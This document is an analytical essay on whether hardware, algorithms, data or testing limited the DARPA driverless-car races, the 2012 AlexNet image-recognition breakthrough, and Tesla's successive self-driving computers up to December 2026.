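DARPA held races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004 and October 2005. Nobody was on board, and the teams could not steer the vehicles by remote control.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 |
| Length of course | 229 km | 212 km |
| Furthest distance | 12 km | 212 km |
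| Finishers | 0 | 5 |

This is close to a natural experiment, because the task stayed roughly the same while the results changed greatly in 19 months. If faster hardware had made the difference, the 2005 vehicles should have had much more computing power.

Processors at most doubled in speed between the 2004 and 2005 races, while the best distance rose about 18-fold. Carnegie Mellon's truck Sandstorm, which went furthest in 2004 and came second in 2005, even appears to have switched from server processors to smaller laptop-class ones. Sensors changed little. The leading vehicles in both years used laser scanners, satellite positioning and devices that measured the vehicle's motion. The most novel sensor of 2005 was a spinning laser scanner with 64 beams, built by the engineer David Hall, and the truck that carried it did not finish.

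Software changed much more. The 2005 winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford began work on only after the first race. Its lasers swept the ground ahead, and its software marked an obstacle where neighbouring points differed too much in height. This worked very badly on rough roads because, when the car pitched over a bump, two readings of the same flat ground taken a moment apart could give different heights.

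The team solved this by treating each height as uncertain, and more so the longer the time between two readings. The software marked an obstacle only when a real height difference was probable enough. The team set the thresholds by having a person drive the car and having the software treat any ground under the wheels as safe. In the team's test, the share of safe ground that the software mistook for obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The improvement required some recorded driving and a better method, but hardly any extra computing.

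Stanley also learned during the race. Its lasers could measure the ground only about 25 metres ahead, which was not far enough to drive safely at higher speeds. The software therefore recorded the colours of ground that the laser readings showed to be smooth, and searched the camera image for the same colours further away. This extended its view to about 70 metres. DARPA's vehicle of the 1980s used a similar colour method, but Stanley kept correcting the colours with new laser readings as the road changed.

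Teams also tested more. Many of the 2004 entrants had hardly driven as complete vehicles before they arrived. Sandstorm had rolled over in a test shortly before that race, and its team spent some of the remaining time on repairs. In July 2005 Sandstorm drove 200 miles around a racetrack in seven hours without stopping, which was farther than the race would require. The effects of testing and software on the improvement can't be separated, because the teams used each test to find the next fault to fix.

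The distances probably exaggerate the progress between 2004 and 2005. The 2004 course reached a difficult mountain road after about 11 kilometres, and Sandstorm got stuck there. In 2005 the hardest mountain pass came near the end, so a vehicle could cover most of the course before reaching it. Nearly twice as many teams applied in 2005, which also made it likelier that at least one would succeed. But even if both effects were large, they would not explain how five vehicles finished.

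Hardware may well have prevented a drive like Stanley's ten years earlier, though it did not stop the vehicles of 2004. Stanley carried six Pentium M computers. Together they could run about 30 billion instructions per second (BIPS), if they did as much work per clock cycle as the Pentium III, though the race software used only some of them. The total is more than a thousand times the speed of Navlab 5's laptop and is within DARPA's range. Stanley's task was still easier than the one DARPA had set in 1983, because the organisers' route marked out a corridor and the car only had to find the safe part of it.

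### The urban race of 2007

In November 2007, DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in California. The vehicles had six hours to cover about 96 kilometres while obeying traffic rules. They had to merge, overtake, park, and take their turn at junctions alongside other robots and about 50 cars with human drivers. Eleven vehicles started and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won, and Stanford's came second.

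The computers and sensors had improved this time. Boss carried ten dual-core computers, which perhaps delivered 200 BIPS, twice DARPA's upper estimate. Five of the six finishers now carried Hall's spinning scanner, which measured about a million distances per second in all directions. This made it much easier to detect another car at a junction. Stanley's sensors nearly all pointed forwards, so a vehicle with those sensors could not have done the same task, however good its software.

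The race left out much of what makes city driving hard. There were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. DARPA gave the teams a digital map with the lanes and stop lines, so the cars did not have to read signs. The race was held in daylight and good weather, speeds stayed below about 50 km/h, and the organisers could stop any vehicle by radio. Even so, DARPA removed five of the eleven cars, and two of the six finishers, from MIT and Cornell, collided at low speed.

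In 2007 the cars therefore mostly had to find the road, other vehicles and fixed obstacles. They didn't have to recognise a child at the kerb or guess whether a cyclist was about to turn. The students who tried to recognise moving people for VaMP in the 1990s had been short of computing power. By 2007 the computers were hundreds of times faster, but still no method could recognise moving people reliably.

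Whether hardware was the main limit depended on the task. For following a clear road under supervision, it had stopped being the main limit by 1987, about 13 years before a vehicle could carry DARPA's 10 BIPS, and algorithms made the difference. In motorway traffic, both processors and cameras were still a limit in the mid-1990s. In the desert, hardware probably remained a limit until around 2000, but between 2004 and 2005 the limits were algorithms and testing. Data held back the first version of ALVINN but mattered little to the other vehicles, whose engineers wrote most of the software by hand. Validation did not yet limit any of these demonstrations, because each had a safety driver on board or a closed course. The demonstrations could not have provided much validation either. The six vehicles that finished the 2007 race drove fewer than 600 kilometres in total during it, and two of them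 collided with each other.

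## Image recognition and the 2012 breakthrough

The cars in the 2007 urban race could not reliably recognise pedestrians. The methods that later made this possible came from research on a simpler task, naming the main object in a photograph. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in this task by such a wide margin that most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two. Similar networks became the core of car perception, including in Tesla's cars, so whatever had delayed these networks probably delayed driverless cars too.

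*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) credits AlexNet to Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet, released in 2009, is a collection of labelled photographs that had grown to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories by 2012. Its makers took the images from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. From 2010, an annual contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories, and tested their programs on 150,000 others. More than fifty institutions had taken part by 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

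A program could make five guesses for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on all of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

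The team trained each network on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed to draw video games by doing many simple calculations at once. The training run went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the GPUs' memory and how long they were willing to wait. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

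This is good evidence about what limited image recognition in 2012, but weaker evidence about why nobody had built such a network in 2005. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell to 2.25% by 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

### What the network computes

AlexNet is a convolutional network whose first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the pixels under it by the weights, and adds up the products. The total is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

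Each filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a dog looks like in each corner. With this sharing, the first layer has only about 35,000 weights, instead of the roughly 44 billion it would need if every output had its own weight for every input. The whole network has 60 million weights, roughly 1,600 times as many as Pomerleau's ALVINN.

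The team also used two newer methods, one of which was the rectified unit. Most earlier networks passed each total through a curve that flattens out for large values. On the flat part, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so training slows down. A rectified unit avoids this by replacing negative totals with zero and leaving positive ones alone. In a test on a smaller network, rectified units reached the same training error six times faster.

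Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning patterns that also hold for new ones. For each training image, it switches off each unit in two of the large layers with a probability of one half, so a unit can't depend on any particular other unit. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

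### Training it on older computers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They suggest assuming that training achieves about 30% of a processor's peak speed. For two GTX 580s this gives just under six days, which matches what the team reported. The same calculation gives rough times for older machines:

| Hardware | Peak speed, billion FLOP per second | One training run |
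|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 2000 (1 GHz Pentium III) | 4 | 12 years |
| Desktop computer, late 2006 (four cores) | 85 | 7 months |
| One graphics card, late 2006 (GeForce 8800 GTX) | 350 | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Two GTX 580s, on sale from late 2010 | 3,200 | 6 days |

In 2000, a laboratory would have needed about a hundred desktop computers to train the network in six or seven weeks, even if they had shared the work perfectly. By the end of 2006, a couple of graphics cards could in principle have done it in a month. Memory would have been a problem, because the weights and the two other numbers that training stores for each weight would have filled about 720 of a card's 768 megabytes.

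One run would not have been enough, however. According to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. About 60 consecutive six-day runs fit in a year, but they would have taken about 35 years on the desktop computer of 2006. Krizhevsky probably stopped many runs early, so this comparison overstates the difference, but it supports Moravec's 1976 argument that researchers need fast machines to find out what works.

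Running the trained network takes far less compute than training it. One image takes about 1.4 billion FLOP by Erdil and Besiroglu's method. The computers in Boss, the car that won the 2007 race, could probably have run AlexNet dozens of times per second. A car has to find every road user in a scene, which takes much more compute than naming one object. Still, cars had enough inference compute for a useful network of this kind about five years before anyone had trained one.

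Moravec's figure of 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter is the nearest thing to an early hardware forecast for this task. If one instruction does about one operation, a computer of that speed could run AlexNet seven times a second, so the figure was quite good for inference. It did not account for training, which would have taken about a year and a half at that speed.

### Graphics processors without ImageNet

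Other researchers were already training convolutional networks on GPUs. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues) reported the best published results on three standard image datasets. The error rate was 0.35% on handwritten digits and 2.53% on photographs of toys, but 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories.

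A year later, and several months before AlexNet's win, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their networks could match people at recognising handwritten digits and at reading traffic signs, a real part of driving. So GPUs and convolutional networks were enough for narrow tasks, in which all the examples of a category look much alike. They had not yet produced a program that could recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

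The obvious difference is data. Before ImageNet, most labelled collections had only tens of thousands of images, though LabelMe had hundreds of thousands, with the objects outlined. Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that a label chosen from 1,000 categories supplies about 10 bits of information. The contest's training labels therefore supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. The network still overfitted, so the team had to train on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Otherwise, it would have had to use much smaller networks. Caltech-256, one of the larger earlier collections, had about 30,000 images in 256 categories, so its labels supplied about a fiftieth as much information as the contest's.

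The team later blamed a lack of both data and computation for holding back earlier neural networks. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they wrote that the networks of the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In the epilogue, they called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".

ImageNet helped other methods little, though. On the 2010 contest's test images, that year's winner had an error of 28.2%, and the best result published before AlexNet, from a method with hand-designed features, was 25.7%. AlexNet, trained on the same data as those methods, had an error of 17.0%. By 2012 more data was also bringing smaller gains. When the team pretrained a network on all 15 million images, its error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% without pretraining, and some of that improvement may have come from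 an extra layer.

Image recognition, much like the hypothetical pedestrian detector, therefore needed both more hardware and more data. Faster processors alone produced systems that were excellent at reading digits and signs, and more data alone modestly improved the older methods.

### How much was new in the algorithm?

The basic method dated from 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. Karpathy notes in *Deep Neural Nets* that the network had only about 1,000 units and 7,291 training images of 16 by 16 pixels, but that the paper otherwise reads like a modern one. AlexNet had 650 times as many units and 165 times as many images, each nearly 600 times larger.

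Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and added modern methods, including dropout and rectified units. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, this cut its error by more than half without more compute or data. Better algorithms would therefore have been useful even in 1989. But a miniature vision transformer, a much newer kind of network, performed badly when Karpathy limited it to the old network's compute. Some algorithms outperform older ones only on large computers, so researchers in 1989 would have had no reason to adopt them.

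Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested the parts of AlexNet separately. Adjusting each unit's output according to the outputs of its neighbours reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Summarising overlapping patches of the image rather than separate ones reduced it by 0.3 points. A network on two GPUs, with twice as many filters in most layers, had a top-5 error 1.2 points lower than a smaller network on one GPU. Removing any middle layer raised the error on the first guess by about 2 points.

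None of these comes close to explaining the lead of nearly 9 points over the best earlier method. Most of the lead seems to come from training a large convolutional network at all. Rectified units may have been the most important of the newer ideas, because they made training a network that large practical. If their sixfold speed-up on the smaller network carries over to the large one, it was equivalent to about four years of hardware progress, since graphics cards became four to five times faster between late 2006 and late 2010.

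### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

Algorithms improved quickly after 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

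The best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The resulting 44-fold gain depends partly on when the AlexNet team stopped training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. The compute needed for inference also fell by a factor of 18 in five years, which matters more for a network running in a car.

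These figures allow a rough version of the test that runs new software on an old computer. With the methods of 2019 and the ImageNet images, the four-core desktop of 2006 could have reached AlexNet's accuracy in about five days, and the desktop of 2000 in three or four months. In this sense there was a hardware overhang by 2006. But EfficientNet came partly from an automated search through many possible networks, which nobody could have afforded in 2006. The newer networks might also have run less efficiently on an old processor than assumed here.

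Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a faster rate, the nine-month halving time mentioned earlier, from the published results of many networks. Their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it is consistent with a halving time of 16 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses nine months for image recognition, and 8.4 months for language models.

A single rate of algorithmic progress is probably misleading, because the rate depends on the accuracy one picks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for getting the first guess right 60% of the time, but less than a month for 88%. Early networks might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a related problem in language models, where the measured rate depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

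Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data contributed to later progress. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network, they attribute about 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. For the largest networks of 2022, the shares were about 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. The small share for data is weak evidence of how much data mattered before 2012, because every network in their comparison came after ImageNet.

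### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) has argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even when a rival idea is better. She calls this the hardware lottery, and neural networks are the main example. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors did only a few calculations at a time and were badly suited to running them. Those processors kept getting faster, so there was little incentive to build more specialised ones. Researchers had to wait for suitable chips until the games industry had paid for their development.

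According to Hooker, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to detect cats, and a year later another team did the same job with four GPUs. LeCun, who built the 1989 network, broadly agrees with Hooker, writing in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software tools "greatly influenced" progress in neural networks.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) disputes the idea that the winners are arbitrary. It argues that brains and neural networks both learn by prediction, using large and fairly unstructured networks, and differ mostly because of their hardware. On this view, GPUs affected the form of successful methods, but the underlying principles would have won on any suitable machine. The essay says that it overstates its case for effect. It also accepts that an algorithm needs hardware that can run it efficiently,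 so it agrees with Hooker that neural networks had to wait for such hardware.

On timing, the more serious weakness in Hooker's account is data. If GPUs had arrived in 1995, researchers would probably have built better digit readers, as Cireşan and colleagues later did, but they would still have lacked a million labelled photographs. Hooker could reply that people would have collected the photographs sooner if they had owned machines that could learn from them. That is plausible, although ImageNet also depended on a web full of pictures and a cheap way to hire labellers.

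Researchers' skepticism about neural networks may also have caused some delay. According to the 2017 prologue, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The GTX 580 and the contest images were both available by the end of 2010, nearly two years before AlexNet won.

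Hardware and data were both limits until about 2009, and more of either alone would not have been enough. Hardware was fast enough for a single training run from about 2007, but repeated experiments were slow until about 2010. Algorithms were less of a limit because the central method dated from 1989, though better ones could have substantially reduced the hardware needed. Validation was not a limit, because the organisers could score a program on 150,000 unseen images and its mistakes were harmless. A single desktop processor reached Moravec's 10,000 MIPS in about 2003, nine years before the 2012 breakthrough.

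## Tesla's claims that its cars had enough hardware, 2016 to 2026

On 19 October 2016, Tesla announced that every car it was building had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" and promised a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* reprints the announcement, which lists eight cameras covering all directions, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward-facing radar, and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one.

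Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the computer "basically a super computer in a car". According to Fehrenbacher (2016), in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, Musk said the new cars were capable of level 5, the industry's term for driving anywhere without a human. He added that Tesla still had to validate the software and get regulators' approval. He expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no Tesla made that trip.

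In 1983 DARPA had estimated how much computing its vehicle would need. Tesla only compared its new computer with the previous one, and a 40-fold increase did not show how much more computing the cars might need. Nobody could test Tesla's claim either, because the self-driving software did not exist. For a time the new cars could do less than the old ones, because they lacked automatic emergency braking and lane holding until Tesla had calibrated its software for the new hardware.

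### Three computers in seven years

Tesla calls the 2016 equipment Hardware 2. In 2019 it introduced Hardware 3, built around a chip it had designed, and Musk again said that new cars had everything they needed except better software. He predicted more than a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020.

Many customers had already paid for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a software package that cost up to $15,000. Despite the name, the version they received only assisted the driver, who had to supervise it. When Hardware 2 proved inadequate, Tesla gave these customers Hardware 3 computers for free, according to Quartz.

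Hardware 4 followed in early 2023. These are the published specifications of the two computers and their cameras, with the figures for Hardware 4 from Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*:

| | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First fitted | 2019 | 2023 |
| Main chips | 2 | 2 |
| Speed of each chip | 72 TOPS | 122 TOPS |
| Memory bandwidth of each chip | 68 GB per second | 224 GB per second |
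| Front cameras | 1.2 megapixels | 5 megapixels |

Tesla gave up on Hardware 3 slowly. In January 2025 Musk said of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving (FSD), "we're going to have to upgrade people's Hardware 3 computer." That October the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that the company had "not completely given up" on Hardware 3.

On an earnings call on 22 April 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD" (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). He blamed its memory bandwidth, which he put at an eighth of Hardware 4's. About four million cars have Hardware 3. Musk offered owners who had bought FSD either a discount on a newer car or a refit, for which Tesla might have to build small factories in large cities.

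The refit would include new cameras. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) also calls both the computers and the cameras inadequate. Musk did not explain what was wrong with the cameras. The newer front cameras have about twice as many pixels across, so with the same lens they could resolve an object at about twice the distance. Tesla's newer software may also simply work best with images from the cameras it trained on.

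Musk's admission is more credible than his earlier claims because it exposed Tesla to lawsuits and the cost of refitting cars. But he described an eightfold gap, while the published specifications differ by a factor of 3.3.

### The bandwidth limit

If a chip reads all of a network's weights from memory on every pass, then

passes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of model read per pass.

Consider a network with two billion weights of one byte each, or 2 gigabytes. The last column shows how far a car travels between passes at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second:

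| One chip | Bandwidth | Most passes per second | Distance between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, as specified | 68 GB per second | 34 | 0.9 m |
| Hardware 3, by Musk's ratio | 28 GB per second | 14 | 2.1 m |
| Hardware 4 | 224 GB per second | 112 | 0.3 m |

Musk explained the discrepancy at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), he said Tesla had designed Hardware 3 to have a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth, but it effectively had about an eighth. He blamed a component licensed from another company for the chip's internal network, and likened the problem to a hardware bug. He did not name the company or say when Tesla found the fault.

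So Patel and Kostovic were comparing the chips' specified performance, while Musk was comparing their actual performance. An eighth of 224 gigabytes per second is 28, about 40% of the figure Tesla published in 2019. This difference probably explains the conflict, although the explanation relies on Musk's account. Patel and Kostovic had already inferred in 2023, from the specifications alone, that Hardware 3's processors were hard to keep busy.

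(There is a smaller conflict over Hardware 4. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* puts its bandwidth at about 384 gigabytes per second. Patel and Kostovic's figure follows from the memory they describe, which has 128 data lines, each carrying 14 billion bits per second. Electrek's figure would fit two chips with slightly slower memory.)

Tesla's 2019 claim would have been wrong even without the fault. At its specified bandwidth, Hardware 3 could run a 2-gigabyte network only 34 times per second, less than a third as often as Hardware 4.

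The bandwidth limit affects some networks more than others. A small network can stay in the chip's own fast memory, which in Hardware 4 holds about 100 megabytes. A larger one can still run quickly if the chip uses each weight many times after reading it. Convolutional networks reuse their filter weights this way. AlexNet uses each weight in its first layer about 3,000 times per image.

A Hardware 3 chip, with 72 TOPS and 28 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, can do about 2,600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each use of a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip has to use each weight about 1,300 times per reading to keep its processors from waiting for memory. For Hardware 4 the figure is about 270. The shortage of bandwidth may not have mattered much in 2019, when Tesla relied on convolutional networks.

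### How larger models changed what was enough

Tesla's early networks found lanes, vehicles and traffic lights in the camera images, and programmers wrote most of the rules for how the car should respond. From about 2021 Tesla began using transformers, networks that can relate each part of their input to every other part. A transformer can combine the views from eight cameras with one another and with views from a few seconds earlier. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the handwritten driving rules with a network.

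On the April call, Musk said that for an "auto-regressive transformer, memory bandwidth is the choke point". An autoregressive network produces its output in steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Language models write this way, one piece of a word at a time, and a driving network could plan a path one point at a time. The chip has to finish each step before starting the next, so it has to read the weights from memory again for every step, and it may use each weight only once per reading.

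Suppose, as an illustration, that a 2-gigabyte network plans a path in ten steps. Hardware 4 could make about 11 plans per second. Hardware 3 could make 1.4, so a car at 108 km/h would travel 21 metres between plans. Yet the processors in Hardware 3 are fast enough for about 18,000 steps per second, so they would be using less than a thousandth of their speed. By the usual measure, TOPS, the chip would seem to have plenty of computing power to spare.

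Hardware 3 would need a version of the network an eighth of the size, or 250 megabytes, to run it as often as Hardware 4 does. Tesla makes smaller versions by distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, promised on the April call that Hardware 3 cars would get a distilled form of FSD version 14 by the end of June. It would have basically the same features but still need a person to supervise. A smaller network can usually copy most of what a large one does, but its performance probably drops most in rare situations, which matter most when nobody is supervising.

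Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has a similar problem with its largest models. The company writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that models combining vision and language are good at interpreting unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals at a collision, but too slow to control the car directly. Faster networks control the car, with hints from the slower models.

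Electrek (2025) argues that whenever Tesla launches a new computer, it gradually shifts its efforts to bigger models that do not fit on the old one. If so, Hardware 3 fell short partly because Tesla moved on to bigger models for Hardware 4.

There is probably some truth in this, but Hardware 3 was Tesla's best computer for about four years. Tesla had every reason to make it drive unsupervised during that time, and failed. Better methods might still make that possible. The inference compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years. If driving networks improved at a similar rate, an eightfold gap would close before the end of the decade. So Musk's statement is best understood as a judgement about the networks Tesla can build now. It is still strong evidence against what Tesla told buyers, since many of these cars will be scrapped before the arrival of any network that can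 drive them unsupervised.

### What Nvidia and Mobileye said was enough

The chipmaker Nvidia also said how much hardware a driverless car needed. In October 2017 it announced Pegasus, a computer for fully driverless taxis, which it planned to supply to developers from 2018. Nvidia said Pegasus could perform 320 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and had a memory bandwidth of more than 1,000 gigabytes per second.

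The two chips in Hardware 4 have a combined speed of about 243 TOPS and a combined bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second. On paper, Pegasus was the more powerful computer. If Hardware 4 is enough to drive without supervision, Pegasus probably was too, about eight years before Tesla's cars drove unsupervised. Developers in 2018 lacked software that could make use of it.

But Pegasus used about 500 watts and was far too expensive for an ordinary family car. Hardware 4 is labeled for at most 160 watts. Patel and Kostovic wrote in 2023 that Waymo and its rival Cruise were using graphics processors that cost ten times as much as Tesla's chips. Tesla could not do the same because it was putting a computer in every car it sold, whether or not the buyer paid for FSD. Its hardware had to be both powerful enough and cheap enough, which is a much harder goal than Nvidia's.

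Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies camera systems and chips for driver assistance, replied to figures like Nvidia's by arguing that trillions of operations per second (TOPS) is a poor measure, because driving software mixes several kinds of calculation and a chip with suitable processors for each can do more with fewer TOPS. In 2022 Mobileye announced a chip for driverless cars with only 176 TOPS. Mobileye had a commercial reason to dislike the measure, since its own chips scored badly on it.

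The experience of Hardware 3 supports Mobileye's position, and so does a comparison of Hardware 4 with Nvidia's later chip, Thor. Nvidia gave Thor's speed as 2,000 trillion operations per second, 16 times that of one Hardware 4 chip. Electrek puts Thor's memory bandwidth at about 273 gigabytes per second, only 1.2 times that of Hardware 4. Thor would be about a fifth faster on a network that uses each weight once per read from memory. It could be many times faster on one that uses each weight thousands of times per read, so no single number can describe its advantage on both networks.

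The same caution applies to AI5, Tesla's next chip, which Musk has said will be 40 times better than Hardware 4 "by some metrics". Tom's Hardware estimated from a photograph of the module that its memory bandwidth would be 768 to 1,536 gigabytes per second, three to seven times Hardware 4's.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

In 2016 Tesla said its radar could see through "heavy rain, fog, dust and even the car ahead". It began leaving radar out of its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. It has never sold a car with lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Tesla thus came to think that its cars needed more computing power but fewer kinds of sensor.

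Musk has argued that cameras must be sufficient in principle, because people drive using their eyes on roads designed for human drivers. Lidar adds cost and cannot read signs or the colour of a traffic light, so a car needs excellent camera vision anyway. In Musk's view, lidar adds little once a car has that. He has also said that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when their readings conflict with the cameras', the car has to select which to use.

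The cost of sensors affects not only profit but also how many cars can carry them and record driving. But Tesla has been less firmly opposed to radar than to lidar. Patel and Kostovic report that Tesla was willing to use radar again if it could get a good enough one, and that it had designed one for Hardware 4.

Waymo argues that cameras alone are not enough. Its cars use cameras for signs and colours, lidar for precise shapes, and radar for speeds and for seeing through rain, fog and dust. If one type of sensor fails or misses something, another may compensate. Waymo cites its 200 million driverless miles as proof. Those miles show that the combination works, but not that cameras alone would fall short, because Waymo has not run a comparable fleet on cameras alone.

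A simple example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose a car's cameras miss one stationary lorry in 10,000 and its lidar misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, and the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses one in 10 million. But if each sensor also reports an imaginary obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, the car will brake for nothing about twice as often as it would with one sensor, which is dangerous on a motorway. A network that weighs both sensors' readings together can avoid much of this extra braking. The misses are also never fully independent, because heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar.

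The choice of sensors also affects how much computing the car needs. Lidar measures distance directly, while a car with only cameras has to infer it with a neural network. Waymo also uses detailed maps, which it says let the onboard computer use its processing power for whatever is new or moving. Tesla's approach therefore required more onboard computing, but its cost limits kept the computer small.

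The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it seems because it shows that eyes are enough for a driver with a human brain, but not how much computing a car would need to do the same with cameras.

### Tesla's driverless service in December 2026

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee supervising in each car. By April 2026 it was giving some rides in Austin, Dallas and Houston without an employee in the car. In August, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) put the fleet at only about two dozen cars, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be operating without supervisors.

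It has grown quickly since then, though it is hard to tell by how much. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, without saying whether this total included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

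If all of the extra 9 million miles were unsupervised, the fleet averaged about 700,000 miles a week over those three months. A busy taxi might cover 2,000 miles a week, so this would have taken about 350 cars. That is possible, but the fleet would have had to grow about fifteenfold within weeks. It seems more likely that the larger figure includes a lot of supervised driving.

Tesla is still well behind Waymo. Its cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo was driving seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

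The fleet now includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs operate in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December. When one gets stuck, Tesla staff move it remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Musk said at the meeting that Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs in December but had not finished the software that would let owners free a stuck car themselves.

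The service runs on Hardware 4. Musk said in April that owners would need to convert Hardware 3 cars to Hardware 4 before adding them to the fleet. The Cybercabs almost certainly use a version of Hardware 4 too, because Tesla does not expect to mass-produce AI5 until the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

Hardware 4 is therefore the first Tesla computer shown to be enough for driverless operation, at least on chosen routes and with remote help. The service also shows that a car can carry passengers without lidar or anyone at the wheel. Tesla has far fewer driverless miles than Waymo, which makes it harder to tell whether its cars are as safe.

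But Tesla's 2016 claim went well beyond a taxi service in a few cities. It was about customers' own cars, and Musk meant that they would drive themselves anywhere. In April 2026 he guessed that unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars in the fourth quarter. By October he had moved this to 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). In December he was "99% confident" that it would work everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). The 1.7 million people who pay for FSD still have to supervise it.

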